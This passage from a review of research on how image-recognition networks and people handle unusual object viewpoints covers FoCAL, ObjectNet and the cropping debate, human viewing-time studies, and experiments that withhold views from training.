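| Photographs and random views of 3D models | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| Photographs and difficult views of 3D models | 59.61% | 83.13% |

The improvement left accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged and, unlike AlexNet's, carried over to new objects. Having nine examples of each category probably helped, because a network cannot recognise nine different sofas by memorising one.

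The benefit was far smaller on real pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy had risen by about 50 points on difficult renderings, but it rose only from 64.68% to 66.04% on videos of everyday objects, and from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with controlled viewpoints. Real photographs contain fewer worst-case views, so there was less to gain, and other difficulties such as cluttered rooms remained. The network may also have learned something specific to rendered images. Ruan and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

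### Turning the input before recognising it

Another approach changes the image instead of the classifier. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoCAL, a method partly inspired by mental rotation. FoCAL generates several versions of an image, picks the one that looks most typical and gives it to the classifier.

For a change of viewpoint, a program called TRELLIS first builds a 3D model from the single picture, guessing the hidden sides. FoCAL draws this model from up to 60 directions and scores each view using two existing models. CLIP favours views that match one category much better than the others. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, provides the other score. FoCAL adds random noise to the view and measures how well the generator can work out what was added, which is usually easier for typical images.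 The two scores combine into an "energy" $E$, which is low for typical images. If $t(x)$ is a changed version of image $x$, FoCAL picks

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} E\big(t(x)\big)$$

The researchers ranked views of about 15,000 3D objects by how hard they were for the classifier, a version of CLIP adapted to objects without backgrounds. On the hardest views, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%. Most of this improvement came from generating any new view, since picking one at random from those TRELLIS generated gave 56.2%. Choosing the most typical view made more difference to the average over all difficulty levels, which was 79.5%, compared with 67.8% for a random choice. TRELLIS had learned from the collection that supplied these objects, which may have helped it guess their hidden sides.

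The method also improved results on frames from real videos. The researchers picked frames in which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, then repeated the test with a limit of 0.5. The table compares FoCAL with two simpler methods.

| Method | Frames below 0.3 | Frames below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.71% | 28.5% |
| Random rotation in the picture plane | 38.8% | 46.6% |
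| One fixed view of the TRELLIS model | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| FoCAL | 49.5% | 55.3% |

The first row is low because the researchers chose frames on which the classifier did badly. Almost any change to such a frame gives the classifier another chance to classify it correctly, which helps explain why rotating it at random worked so well. The fairest measure of FoCAL's choice of view is its lead over the fixed view, which was 3.6 points in one test and 1.9 in the other.

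FoCAL takes about 13 seconds per object, and someone has to decide in advance which kind of change to correct. It can also reduce accuracy on images that needed no correction. Singhal and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs rotated in the picture plane by random multiples of 45 degrees. CLIP's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.9% on the rotated photographs but fell from 77.1% to 75.2% on upright ones. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 62.4% on rotated photographs and fell from 73.3% to 64.4% on upright ones.

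The method's value therefore depends on how common turned images are. If a share $s$ of images is randomly turned and the rest are upright, FoCAL raises CLIP's average accuracy only when $6.9s > 1.9(1-s)$, which means $s$ must be above about 22%. For ResNet-50, the share must exceed 40%. Few ordinary photo collections are likely to contain that many turned images. Correcting only the images that need it would avoid most of the loss. In a preliminary test, the researchers could tell upright from turned images with 95% accuracy by comparing each image's energy with that of copies turned 90 degrees either way.

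## ObjectNet and the time people need to see its pictures

A network may fail on a rendered bus partly because the picture is a rendering. Photographs avoid this problem, but photographers favour canonical views, as *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) points out, so image collections contain too many of them. According to *OOWL500* (2021), people photograph trees from all angles and distances, but dogs mostly in close-ups of the face. *Attribute Descent* (2022) estimated the viewpoints in one photo collection and found that planes, cars and buses were usually within 30 degrees of upright. The camera was usually level with a plane or bus, but above or below a knife.

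Test and training sets taken from the web share these habits, so a network that recognises mugs only when they stand on tables will lose little accuracy on such a test. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes networks trained on ImageNet that had to recognise objects turning in front of a robot's camera. They failed on mugs and soap dispensers at regular intervals, whenever the object turned away from the vertical. The researchers compared these views with ImageNet's pictures by eye and found that ImageNet mostly shows mugs and soap dispensers standing on tables.

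### Photographs taken to order

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built a test set by telling people how to take each picture. They recruited 5,982 workers through Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each worker saw a list of ten objects and picked one they had at home. Their phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation that rotated the box to the assigned position. The worker took the object to the assigned room, turned it to match the box and photographed it from the assigned direction.

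There were four rooms, three camera directions (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 object rotations. Workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have led them to choose similar objects. They could usually get within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. Some objects are hard to balance on a corner, though, so the actual rotations are less evenly spread than the assigned ones.

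The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs and rejected the rest, including many pictures of screens taken by workers who did not have the object. The set covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. It has about 160 photographs of each kind, but the rooms, directions and rotations make 600 combinations, so most combinations are missing for any one kind. Objects had to be common, safe and easy to move, which excluded buses and cows, for example.

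ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids anyone to adjust a model's parameters using its images. Networks can learn the biases of a new dataset from a few examples per category, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which users remove before testing. The border makes it easier to check whether an image has ended up in training data.

Most ObjectNet photographs are ordinary in that they show the object near the centre with little in front of it. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites tests in which networks were most accurate on crops from the middle of ObjectNet images, as they are with much of ImageNet.

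### The original drop and the effect of cropping

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of object. ResNet-152, for example, was right on 29% of the ObjectNet images. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap did not close. Seven people who said which objects they saw in the pictures were right about 95% of the time.

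In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) objected that this test mixes two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, while a photograph of a kitchen may show a dozen. If a plate is in a sink and the network outputs "sink", it has correctly recognised an object but is still marked wrong.

Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 ObjectNet images and tested networks on only what was inside. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures, which leaves a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. When Borji ran both the full and the cropped images through the same code, cropping added 20 to 30 points, but accuracy on the full images was lower than published. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that even a 30-point gain would leave a gap of at least 15 points. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also found that its networks did better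 on the cropped images.

Cropping removes other objects, but it also makes the target larger. A fair comparison needs crops from both sets, since cropping might raise ImageNet scores too. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, cropped images of 50 kinds of object from both sets. ResNet-152, adapted to those 50 kinds, correctly classified 90.3% of the ImageNet crops and 64.5% of the ObjectNet crops. The remaining gap of about 26 points suggests that clutter explains a good part of the original drop, but not most of it.

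Some of the remaining errors come from the dataset rather than the networks. Borji found wrong labels, objects too dimly lit to make out, and categories that people would also confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags.

### Three causes in one score

An ObjectNet photograph can combine an unusual rotation, camera direction and room, so the overall score cannot show which of them caused an error. Rotation and camera direction can also have similar effects. A chair tipped towards a camera beside it can show the same surfaces as an upright chair seen from above.

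Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the drop in accuracy. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms by how well ResNet-152 did in them, then averaged the rankings over all kinds. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The same method gave differences of 15 points for camera direction and 20 for rotation. They concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop, because accuracy returns to roughly ImageNet levels if one keeps only the better conditions.

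However, ranking the results first creates a gap even if the room makes no difference. With about 164 images of each shared kind, each room has about 41 images of that kind. At 29% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.71/41}$, or 7.1 points, and the best and worst of four equal samples differ by about 2.06 standard errors on average. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 15 points, or slightly less because some kinds are much easier than others. For the three camera directions, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. The published gaps for room and camera direction are weak evidence that either matters. Zhao and colleagues' photographs are better evidence because most of them changed only one thing. In those photographs, unfamiliar surroundings harmed performance more than unfamiliar poses did.

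Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet images and used some to retrain the last layer of ResNet-152. With 8 images of each category that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per category had typically added about 37 percentage points. They took the smaller gain as a sign that ObjectNet is difficult because of its poses and settings, which a network cannot learn from a few examples. But the gains on the other datasets seem to be measured from a network that had seen one image per category, while ResNet-152 had already learned the shared categories from ImageNet and so had less to gain.

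### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Much of the original gap has since closed. The table gives accuracy for models from two 2025 studies, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues) and *DINOv3*. In the zero-shot tests, a model that had learned from captioned images matched each picture to a category name without further training. In the other tests, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled photographs.

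| Model | Test | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder | ImageNet classifier | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet classifier | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet classifier | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet classifier | 87.3% | 66.4% |

In the first two rows, the ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 shared kinds, while the ImageNet scores cover 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart. The higher ObjectNet scores therefore don't show that ObjectNet is now easier than ImageNet. On all 313 kinds in ObjectNet, Perception Encoder scored 79.0%. The original study avoided this problem by using the same 113 kinds for both sets.

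With a classifier trained on ImageNet, Perception Encoder gained about 4 points on ImageNet and lost 8 on ObjectNet. The classifier may have learned the habits of ImageNet's photographers, or it may have had more categories to confuse. The best models in these tests still score 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 21 points lower.

Researchers still use ObjectNet. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) includes it among 26 zero-shot tests of retrained models. The model that did best on ObjectNet scored 91.3% there and 95.8% on ImageNet. These figures are mean recall, which is the average of the accuracies for each category, and they should not be compared with those in the table.

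### Better generalisation or wider training data?

As with the networks that Abbas and Deny tested, the higher scores may come from wider training data rather than better generalisation. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures, which probably include many mugs lying on their sides.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested part of this explanation. The researchers removed training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's pictures do, then trained CLIP models on the rest. The models lost little accuracy and still generalised much better than ImageNet-trained networks with similar ImageNet scores. Close matches alone therefore cannot explain CLIP's lead.

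*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) replied that the reduced training data still contained many drawings, paintings and other renditions, so CLIP had not yet been tested fairly. This criticism applies mainly to test sets of sketches and artworks, but a similar one could apply to ObjectNet, because a training set with no close match to a given test photograph may still show many more poses than ImageNet does. To settle this, researchers would have to control which views a network learns from.

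Training methods also affect results on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues improved their method step by step while keeping the same 2.3 billion images, so new photographs cannot account for the gains. In one step, they cropped the training images heavily, varied the brightness and colour, and flipped some from left to right. This added 2.4 points on ObjectNet but only 0.7 on average across six test sets, including ObjectNet.

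### Minimum viewing time

Mayo and colleagues measured how hard the pictures are for people, which none of these scores does. They used 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 kinds of object. They cropped each image around the object and showed it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask made by scrambling the image. Participants then had as long as they liked to choose one of 50 names.

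Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most participants named the object correctly. The researchers also gave each image a finer score, the number of wrong answers out of 42.

With only seven people per duration, the estimate of how long people need to see a single image is rough. If 60% of all people could name an object after 50 milliseconds, there would still be a 29% chance that fewer than four of the seven did. Averages over hundreds of images are more reliable. Home computer screens caused another error, because some show a picture for about twice the intended 17 milliseconds. When 12 people repeated the test in a laboratory with 200 of the images, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half as high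 as online. At 10 seconds it was almost 100%, about 10 points higher than online.

Most images in both sets were easy. Mayo and colleagues calculate that easy images account for nearly 90% of a model's score on these benchmarks. They describe the spread of difficulty in the two sets as remarkably similar, even though ObjectNet was meant to be more varied. This may be partly because they used only ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear. The percentages in their tables still imply a difference, with about 345 ObjectNet images and 249 ImageNet images in the 10-second group.

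The next table compares model accuracy on the images people recognised fastest and slowest. SWSL is a network trained partly on pictures from social media.

| Network | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 96.9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 57.4% |
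| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 95.6% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 33.6% |
| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14, 336 px) | 98.1% | 73.9% | 96.6% | 70.1% |

All the networks did much worse on the hard images, but people in the laboratory named almost all of them correctly when they had 10 seconds. The human result is partly true by definition, because an image could enter the 10-second group only if most online participants recognised it in that time. It is still informative because the laboratory participants were different people.

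Larger networks did not always narrow the gap between the sets. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8 on easy images but grew from 28 to 42 on hard ones. Only the CLIP family clearly improved on both, and its large version had a gap of 4 points on hard images.

CLIP's gap is small partly because it scored lower on ImageNet. Its large version was almost 12 points behind SWSL on hard ImageNet images, but almost 13 points ahead on hard ObjectNet images. Mayo and colleagues adapted every network except CLIP to the 50 categories using ImageNet's training and validation images, and the ImageNet test pictures came from the validation set. This may have raised the other networks' ImageNet scores and widened their gaps.

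### Rare for a model, easy for people

Images within one viewing-time group are about equally hard for people, so comparing the two sets within a group helps to separate the effect of rare views from that of difficulty. Among the images that most people recognised after 17 milliseconds, ResNet-152 failed on 6% of those from ImageNet and 15% of those from ObjectNet. Something in the ObjectNet images therefore made them harder for the network without slowing people down. The 10-second group is a weaker comparison because it mixes images that people need a third of a second to recognise with images that take them several seconds.

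The likely reason is that these networks learn from photographs people chose to take, which leave out many everyday views. People often see mugs upside down on a draining rack, shoes on their sides and chairs from above, but few post pictures of these things, so a network trained on ImageNet gets few examples of them. People may also be better at recognising objects from views that are new to them, but viewing times cannot distinguish the effect of this ability from that of experience. Choosing from 50 dissimilar names also makes the task easier, since one visible part may be enough to rule out the other 49.

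Mayo and colleagues compared their ImageNet pictures with an existing set of 16 labels for what is unusual about each one, to find out what makes an image hard for people. Pose was labelled as unusual in 21% of the images people recognised fastest and 23% of those that took longest. None of the labels explained viewing time, though the hard images looked less typical overall, and some were blurred, badly lit or showed a partly hidden object.

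The images that are hard for people overlap with those that are hard for networks. Among images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, those that people needed longer to recognise were learned later in training, and the network reached its final prediction for them in later layers. These two measures, together with the size of the smallest change to an image that would make the network misclassify it, predicted whether people needed a short, medium or long viewing time with 47.7% accuracy.

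## Networks trained with some views withheld

Researchers can ensure that a view is new to a network by building a small training set by hand and leaving out chosen views. They can rarely be sure of this with a model trained on pictures from the web.

In a doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Spandan Madan compares this method to Darwin's study of domestic breeding. Breeders change one trait at a time under known conditions, and Darwin argued that the same principles should hold in nature. With computer graphics, researchers can change only the viewpoint. But they are still assuming that what holds for a few thousand rendered cars also holds for billions of photographs.

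### A grid of cars and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, asked whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They later published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations* (2022).

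The researchers rendered 15,000 street scenes containing five models of car. They varied the camera's direction over a quarter circle around the car and divided this into five ranges of 18 degrees, giving a grid of 25 combinations of car and range. They withheld one combination in each row and column for testing, and trained networks on some or all of the other 20. The table shows one possible arrangement with ten combinations in use.

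| | 0–18° | 18–36° | 36–54° | 54–72° | 72–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | withheld | training | training | unused | unused |
| Car B | unused | withheld | training | training | unused |
| Car C | unused | unused | withheld | training | training |
| Car D | training | unused | unused | withheld | training |
| Car E | training | training | unused | unused | withheld |

A network trained on this grid gets images of Car A from other directions, and of other cars from the direction withheld for Car A, but no images of Car A from that direction.

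The training set always contained 3,400 images, so each combination supplied 340 when there were ten and 170 when there were 20. Any improvement from using more combinations therefore cannot come from having more images.

The networks had to name both the car and the range of directions. Madan and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two accuracies, $\sqrt{a_{\text{car}} \times a_{\text{view}}}$, so a network that got 90% of cars and 40% of directions right would score 60%. They ran the same experiment on photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six kinds of vehicle and six directions, and on handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

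### More variety from the same number of images

Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint steadily raised the combined score on withheld combinations in all four datasets, although accuracy for category or viewpoint alone sometimes fell. The combined score on new images of the combinations used in training dropped somewhat. Madan and colleagues present these results as graphs, without exact figures.

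Accuracy on familiar combinations falls because the network has fewer images of each and more combinations to learn. The gain on withheld combinations probably comes partly from removing a shortcut. If training used only five combinations, each pairing a different car with a different direction, a network could name the cars by direction alone, much as Geirhos and colleagues' network told stars from moons by their location. It would then get every withheld combination wrong. With 20 combinations, each direction appears with four different cars, so the network has to learn what the cars look like.

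Madan and colleagues tested whether a larger set of combinations helps simply because it is more likely to include views close to the withheld ones. They started with the combinations closest in angle to the withheld ones and then added more distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose, even though the added views were less and less like the test views.

Later work supports the distinction between variety and quantity in training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested networks on photographs of objects that varied in properties such as colour, shape and size. When the training set contained few combinations of these properties, adding new combinations helped with unseen ones, but adding more images of the same combinations did not.

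Madan and colleagues also compared two designs. In the shared design, one network processed the image and split into category and viewpoint branches only in its final layers. In the separate design, each task had its own network. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate design did much better on withheld combinations with five types of network.

Separate networks did better even when the researchers made them so narrow that they had only an eighth as many neurons as an enlarged shared network. The result therefore cannot be explained by two networks having twice as many neurons as one.

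These tests showed no car from below, on its roof, or from more than 50 degrees above the horizontal. They did include views between the side and the back, a range in which the networks had seen no cars at all. More varied training and separate networks helped with those views too.

### Specialised neurons

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues examined individual neurons, the units in a network that each turn their input into a number. A neuron helps identify a Thunderbird seen from a new direction if it responds strongly to Thunderbirds, about equally from every direction, and weakly to other cars. The researchers measured these properties with three scores.

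Let $a_{ij}$ be a neuron's average response to car $i$ from direction $j$, rescaled so that the lowest value in the grid is 0 and the highest is 1. The neuron's preferred car, $i^*$, is the one with the highest average response. Selectivity compares the average response to this car, $\hat{a}$, with the average response to all the others, $\bar{a}$:

$$S_c = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}$$

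Invariance measures how little the response to the preferred car changes with direction:

$$I_v = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$$

Swapping cars and directions gives the neuron's selectivity for direction, $S_v$, and its invariance to the car, $I_c$. If $S_c$ is larger than $S_v$, the neuron counts as a category neuron, and otherwise as a viewpoint neuron. The specialisation score $\Gamma$ is the geometric mean of the two scores that matter for its type:

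$$\Gamma = \begin{cases}\sqrt{S_c I_v} & \text{for a category neuron}\\ \sqrt{S_v I_c} & \text{for a viewpoint neuron}\end{cases}$$

The next table gives invented responses for a neuron in a grid of three cars and three directions.

| | Front | Oblique | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lancer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Third car | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The neuron responds most strongly to the Thunderbird, with an average response of 0.9 compared with 0.15 for the other cars. Its selectivity for the car is $0.75/1.05 = 0.71$, and its invariance to direction is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Its selectivity for direction is only 0.18, so it is a category neuron, with a specialisation of $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.8} = 0.76$.

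If the neuron responds to the Thunderbird only from the front, with values of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, its selectivity for direction rises to 0.67, which makes it a viewpoint neuron. But it is a poor one, with a specialisation of 0.37, because its response to front views depends heavily on the car.

As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose, and so did specialisation. Specialisation was also higher in separate networks than in shared ones. A neuron that is selective for the car cannot also be invariant to the car, so a shared network has to divide its neurons between the tasks. About half the neurons in the shared networks became category neurons and half became viewpoint neurons, but neither group was as specialised as in the separate networks.

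This evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge. The grid of responses also includes the withheld combinations, so a neuron that responds to a withheld view as it does to familiar ones gets a higher invariance score. The measure therefore almost guarantees some link between specialisation and accuracy on those views. To show that specialised neurons cause the improvement, researchers would have to alter the neurons and see whether accuracy changes.

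### Aeroplanes seen from every side and from few

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing some objects from every angle helps networks recognise similar objects they have seen from only a few. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual aeroplanes, using 4,000 rendered images of each. Between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes appeared in every orientation, and the rest appeared in only a small set. In one version, the restricted aeroplanes could turn fully about one axis, but only by roughly 6 and 14 degrees either way about the other two, which leaves less than 1% of all possible orientations.

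The test showed the partly seen aeroplanes in the withheld orientations. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The networks did better than that on three groups of orientations:

- small turns away from an orientation used in training
- turns of a training view in the picture plane
- views with nearly the same silhouette as a training view, such as the back of an aeroplane seen only from the front.

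In all other orientations, accuracy was at or below chance. Increasing the number of aeroplanes shown in every orientation during training raised average accuracy, but mainly for rotations in the picture plane. Results were similar for cars, for irregular objects made of cubes, and for other types of network, including a transformer. Pretraining on ImageNet made little difference.

The researchers summarised the pattern in a formula. If an orientation differs from a training orientation by a turn of angle $\phi$ about an axis $\mathbf{e}$, and the camera points along $\mathbf{c}$, two of its components are

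$$A = 1 - \frac{\phi}{180^\circ}, \qquad E = \left|\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{e}\right|$$

each taken for the training orientation that gives the highest value. $A$ is high for small turns, and $E$ is high for turns in the picture plane. For a single training view, a quarter turn in the picture plane gives $A = 0.5$ and $E = 1$. A quarter turn in depth, about an axis at right angles to the camera, also gives $A = 0.5$, but $E = 0$. Two further components apply the same measures to views with matching silhouettes.

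The correlation between the formula's predictions and the networks' accuracy was above 0.8 in every experiment. The researchers had tuned the formula's 12 parameters to maximise this correlation, so a high value is less impressive than if the predictions had been made in advance. The formula predicts which orientations are easier, but not how accurate a network will be.

The difficult views contained enough information to tell the aeroplanes apart, at least for a network trained on them, so a lack of information does not explain the failures. The networks recognised the fully seen aeroplanes from every orientation, and the researchers chose these aeroplanes at random in each of five runs.

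Cooper and colleagues propose that the successes occur because invariance spreads through shared features. Suppose a neuron responds to a certain shape of engine. Training on the fully seen aeroplanes makes it respond to this shape at many angles. If a partly seen aeroplane has similar engines, the neuron will respond to those at the same angles without further training.

As evidence, they compared each neuron's average response to an aeroplane in the training orientations, $r_1$, with its response in a group of withheld ones, $r_2$:

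$$\delta = 1 - \left|\frac{r_2 - r_1}{r_2 + r_1}\right|$$

Responses of 0.8 and 0.6 give an invariance of 0.86, and responses of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.40. Networks with higher average invariance for the partly seen aeroplanes recognised them more accurately. Invariance for the partly seen aeroplanes was usually within about 0.1 of invariance for the fully seen ones.

That is what one would expect if invariance spreads from one group to the other, but the researchers did not test the mechanism by removing the shared features. Their average also includes only neurons that respond strongly in both groups of orientations, so it leaves out neurons that respond strongly in one group and hardly at all in the other, which are the clearest sign that invariance is missing.

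It is unclear why invariance spreads to rotations in the picture plane but not to most rotations in depth. Cooper and colleagues suspect self-occlusion, since rotating an aircraft in depth can hide an engine behind the fuselage.

### When a network can learn a symmetry

A child can turn a toy over and look at it from every side, but sees a wardrobe from only a few. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, use this example to ask when a network should be able to apply what it learned from the toy to the wardrobe. They use "symmetry" to mean a change, such as a rotation, that leaves an object's category the same.

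The theory relies on a mathematical result about extremely wide networks. Such a network behaves like a rule that compares a new image with every training image and combines the training images' labels, giving more weight to images that are more similar. The network's architecture determines how it measures similarity. This rule is closely related to view interpolation, in which stored views help with recognising new views near them.

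Perin and Deny consider two objects, each shown at $N$ evenly spaced angles. One object has the label $+1$ and the other $-1$. They withhold one image and calculate the error in its predicted label:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

Each $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities between images and measures how well those similarities fit a particular pattern of labels. $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue for the pattern that separates the two objects correctly, and the angle brackets mean an average over all patterns. If the error is below 1, the predicted label has the correct sign.

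The smallest case has two objects and two views of each. Let $s$ be the similarity between the two views of one object, and $d$ the similarity between any view of one object and any view of the other. An image's similarity to itself is 1. The correct pattern has eigenvalue $1 + s - 2d$. The pattern that gives every image the same label has eigenvalue $1 + s + 2d$, and the two patterns that give opposite labels to the two views of one object each have eigenvalue $1 - s$. The table shows three examples.

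| Two views of one object, $s$ | Different objects, $d$ | Error | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | correct |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | correct |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | wrong |

In the last row, the withheld view looks more like the other object than like its own object's remaining view, so the rule gives it the wrong label. According to the theory, the network therefore succeeds only if the objects are sufficiently different from each other and the training views are close enough together that each resembles its neighbours. The network succeeds when the missing view looks like one it has already seen with the right label, and it does not learn what rotation is from seeing other objects turn all the way round.

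Ordinary networks gave similar results. Perin and Deny trained three types of network on handwritten digits, each turned to eight angles, but left out the upright images of one digit. All three were much less accurate on these upright images than on other new images, even though they had seen the nine other digits upright. Training for more than 1,000 rounds did not help. With more closely spaced angles, accuracy rose gradually until the networks succeeded, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned a general rule about rotation.

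The exception is a symmetry that the designer builds into the network. Some networks end by averaging each feature's response over the whole image, so the feature's position makes no difference. For these networks, the theory predicts no error when an object only shifts position, and the experiments confirmed this. Madan and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained on digits in different positions could no longer recognise digits in withheld positions when they removed this averaging step.

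Networks that average over positions made surprisingly few errors on rotated digits, although this averaging does not guarantee success with rotation. Perin and Deny suggest that such networks may pick up on small local patterns that rotated copies of an image share. Their formula fitted these results less well.

The theory seems to conflict with Cooper and colleagues' claim that invariance spreads from one object to another. Perin and Deny found no special mechanism for learning a symmetry, whereas Cooper and colleagues found that networks shown more aeroplanes from all sides were better at recognising the others. The results may differ because aeroplanes have wings, engines and tails in common, so a neuron trained on one can respond to another, while a 5 shares less with a 7. The results may also differ because the theory treats a network's measure of similarity as fixed, although real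 networks change it as they learn. In both studies, seeing other objects from all sides was not enough for a network to recognise an object from every view.

Teaching a model about three-dimensional space can reduce the drop in performance on withheld views. *G³VLA* (2026) tests models that control a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained them with 16 camera positions and withheld another eight. An existing model completed 86.1% of tasks from the training positions and 80.6% from the withheld ones, a drop of 5.5 points. A version that also learned about the geometry of the scene completed 89.1% and 87.0% respectively, a drop of 2.1 points.

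### Teaching people and networks the same objects

People also do better on views between those they have learned than on views beyond them, but experiments on people and networks usually differ in their images, feedback and amount of practice. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, trained both in the same way. A program that imitates the growth of embryos generated three families of lumpy objects, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Members of a family resembled one another, but no single feature defined the family.

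Training had six rounds, each using the same 36 images, which showed two views each of six objects from every family. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right. Each round ended with a test, without feedback, on 51 new images that showed some training objects from new angles and some new objects. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The six networks had already been trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for people's earlier experience.

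The table gives accuracy in the last round for people, and the best accuracy in any round for the networks. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Learners | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| 3 older networks | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| 3 newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% |

Huber and colleagues measured data efficiency as the gain in accuracy on new images per training image. People gained 42 points over six rounds of 36 images, or about 0.19 points per image. The networks' efficiency was similar, contrary to the common view that they need far more examples than people. This similarity applies only to learning a new category after a great deal of other visual experience. The human figures exclude four of the 12 participants for showing no clear learning and one for starting above chance.

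The learners differed more in how closely accuracy on new images kept up with accuracy on the training images. Huber and colleagues call the average gap the generalisation lag:

$$\Delta G = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{train},i} - \text{acc}_{\text{test},i}\right)$$

$E$ is the set of rounds in which training accuracy was above chance and test accuracy had not begun to fall. The lag was 0.2 points for people, 4.8 for ConvNeXt and about 25 for EfficientNet, with the other four networks in between. Networks that did better on ImageNet did not have smaller lags.

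Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training images and only later learn features that carry over to new ones, whereas people learn the general features from the start. Even so, both the networks and the people were already doing better than chance on new images by the second round, and the newer networks ended up ahead.

The measured human lag is also slightly too low, because training accuracy is averaged over a whole round, while the test comes at the end, when people have learned more. They improved by about 7 points a round, so someone who generalised perfectly should have scored roughly 3.5 points higher on the test than in training. The same bias affects the networks, so it does not explain why their lags were larger.

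Memory might explain part of the difference. A network can easily memorise 36 images, which raises its training accuracy without helping it with new ones. People who see each image for less than a third of a second may be unable to memorise the details, and would then show a small lag whether or not they were better at generalising. Giving people longer to study the training images would help separate these explanations.

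## Humans and AI models on the same unusual poses

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid some of their networks' mistakes on rotated objects, such as labelling a tank as a shield. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving people and models the same pictures and answer choices. They also varied how long people could look at each picture.

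### The images and the task

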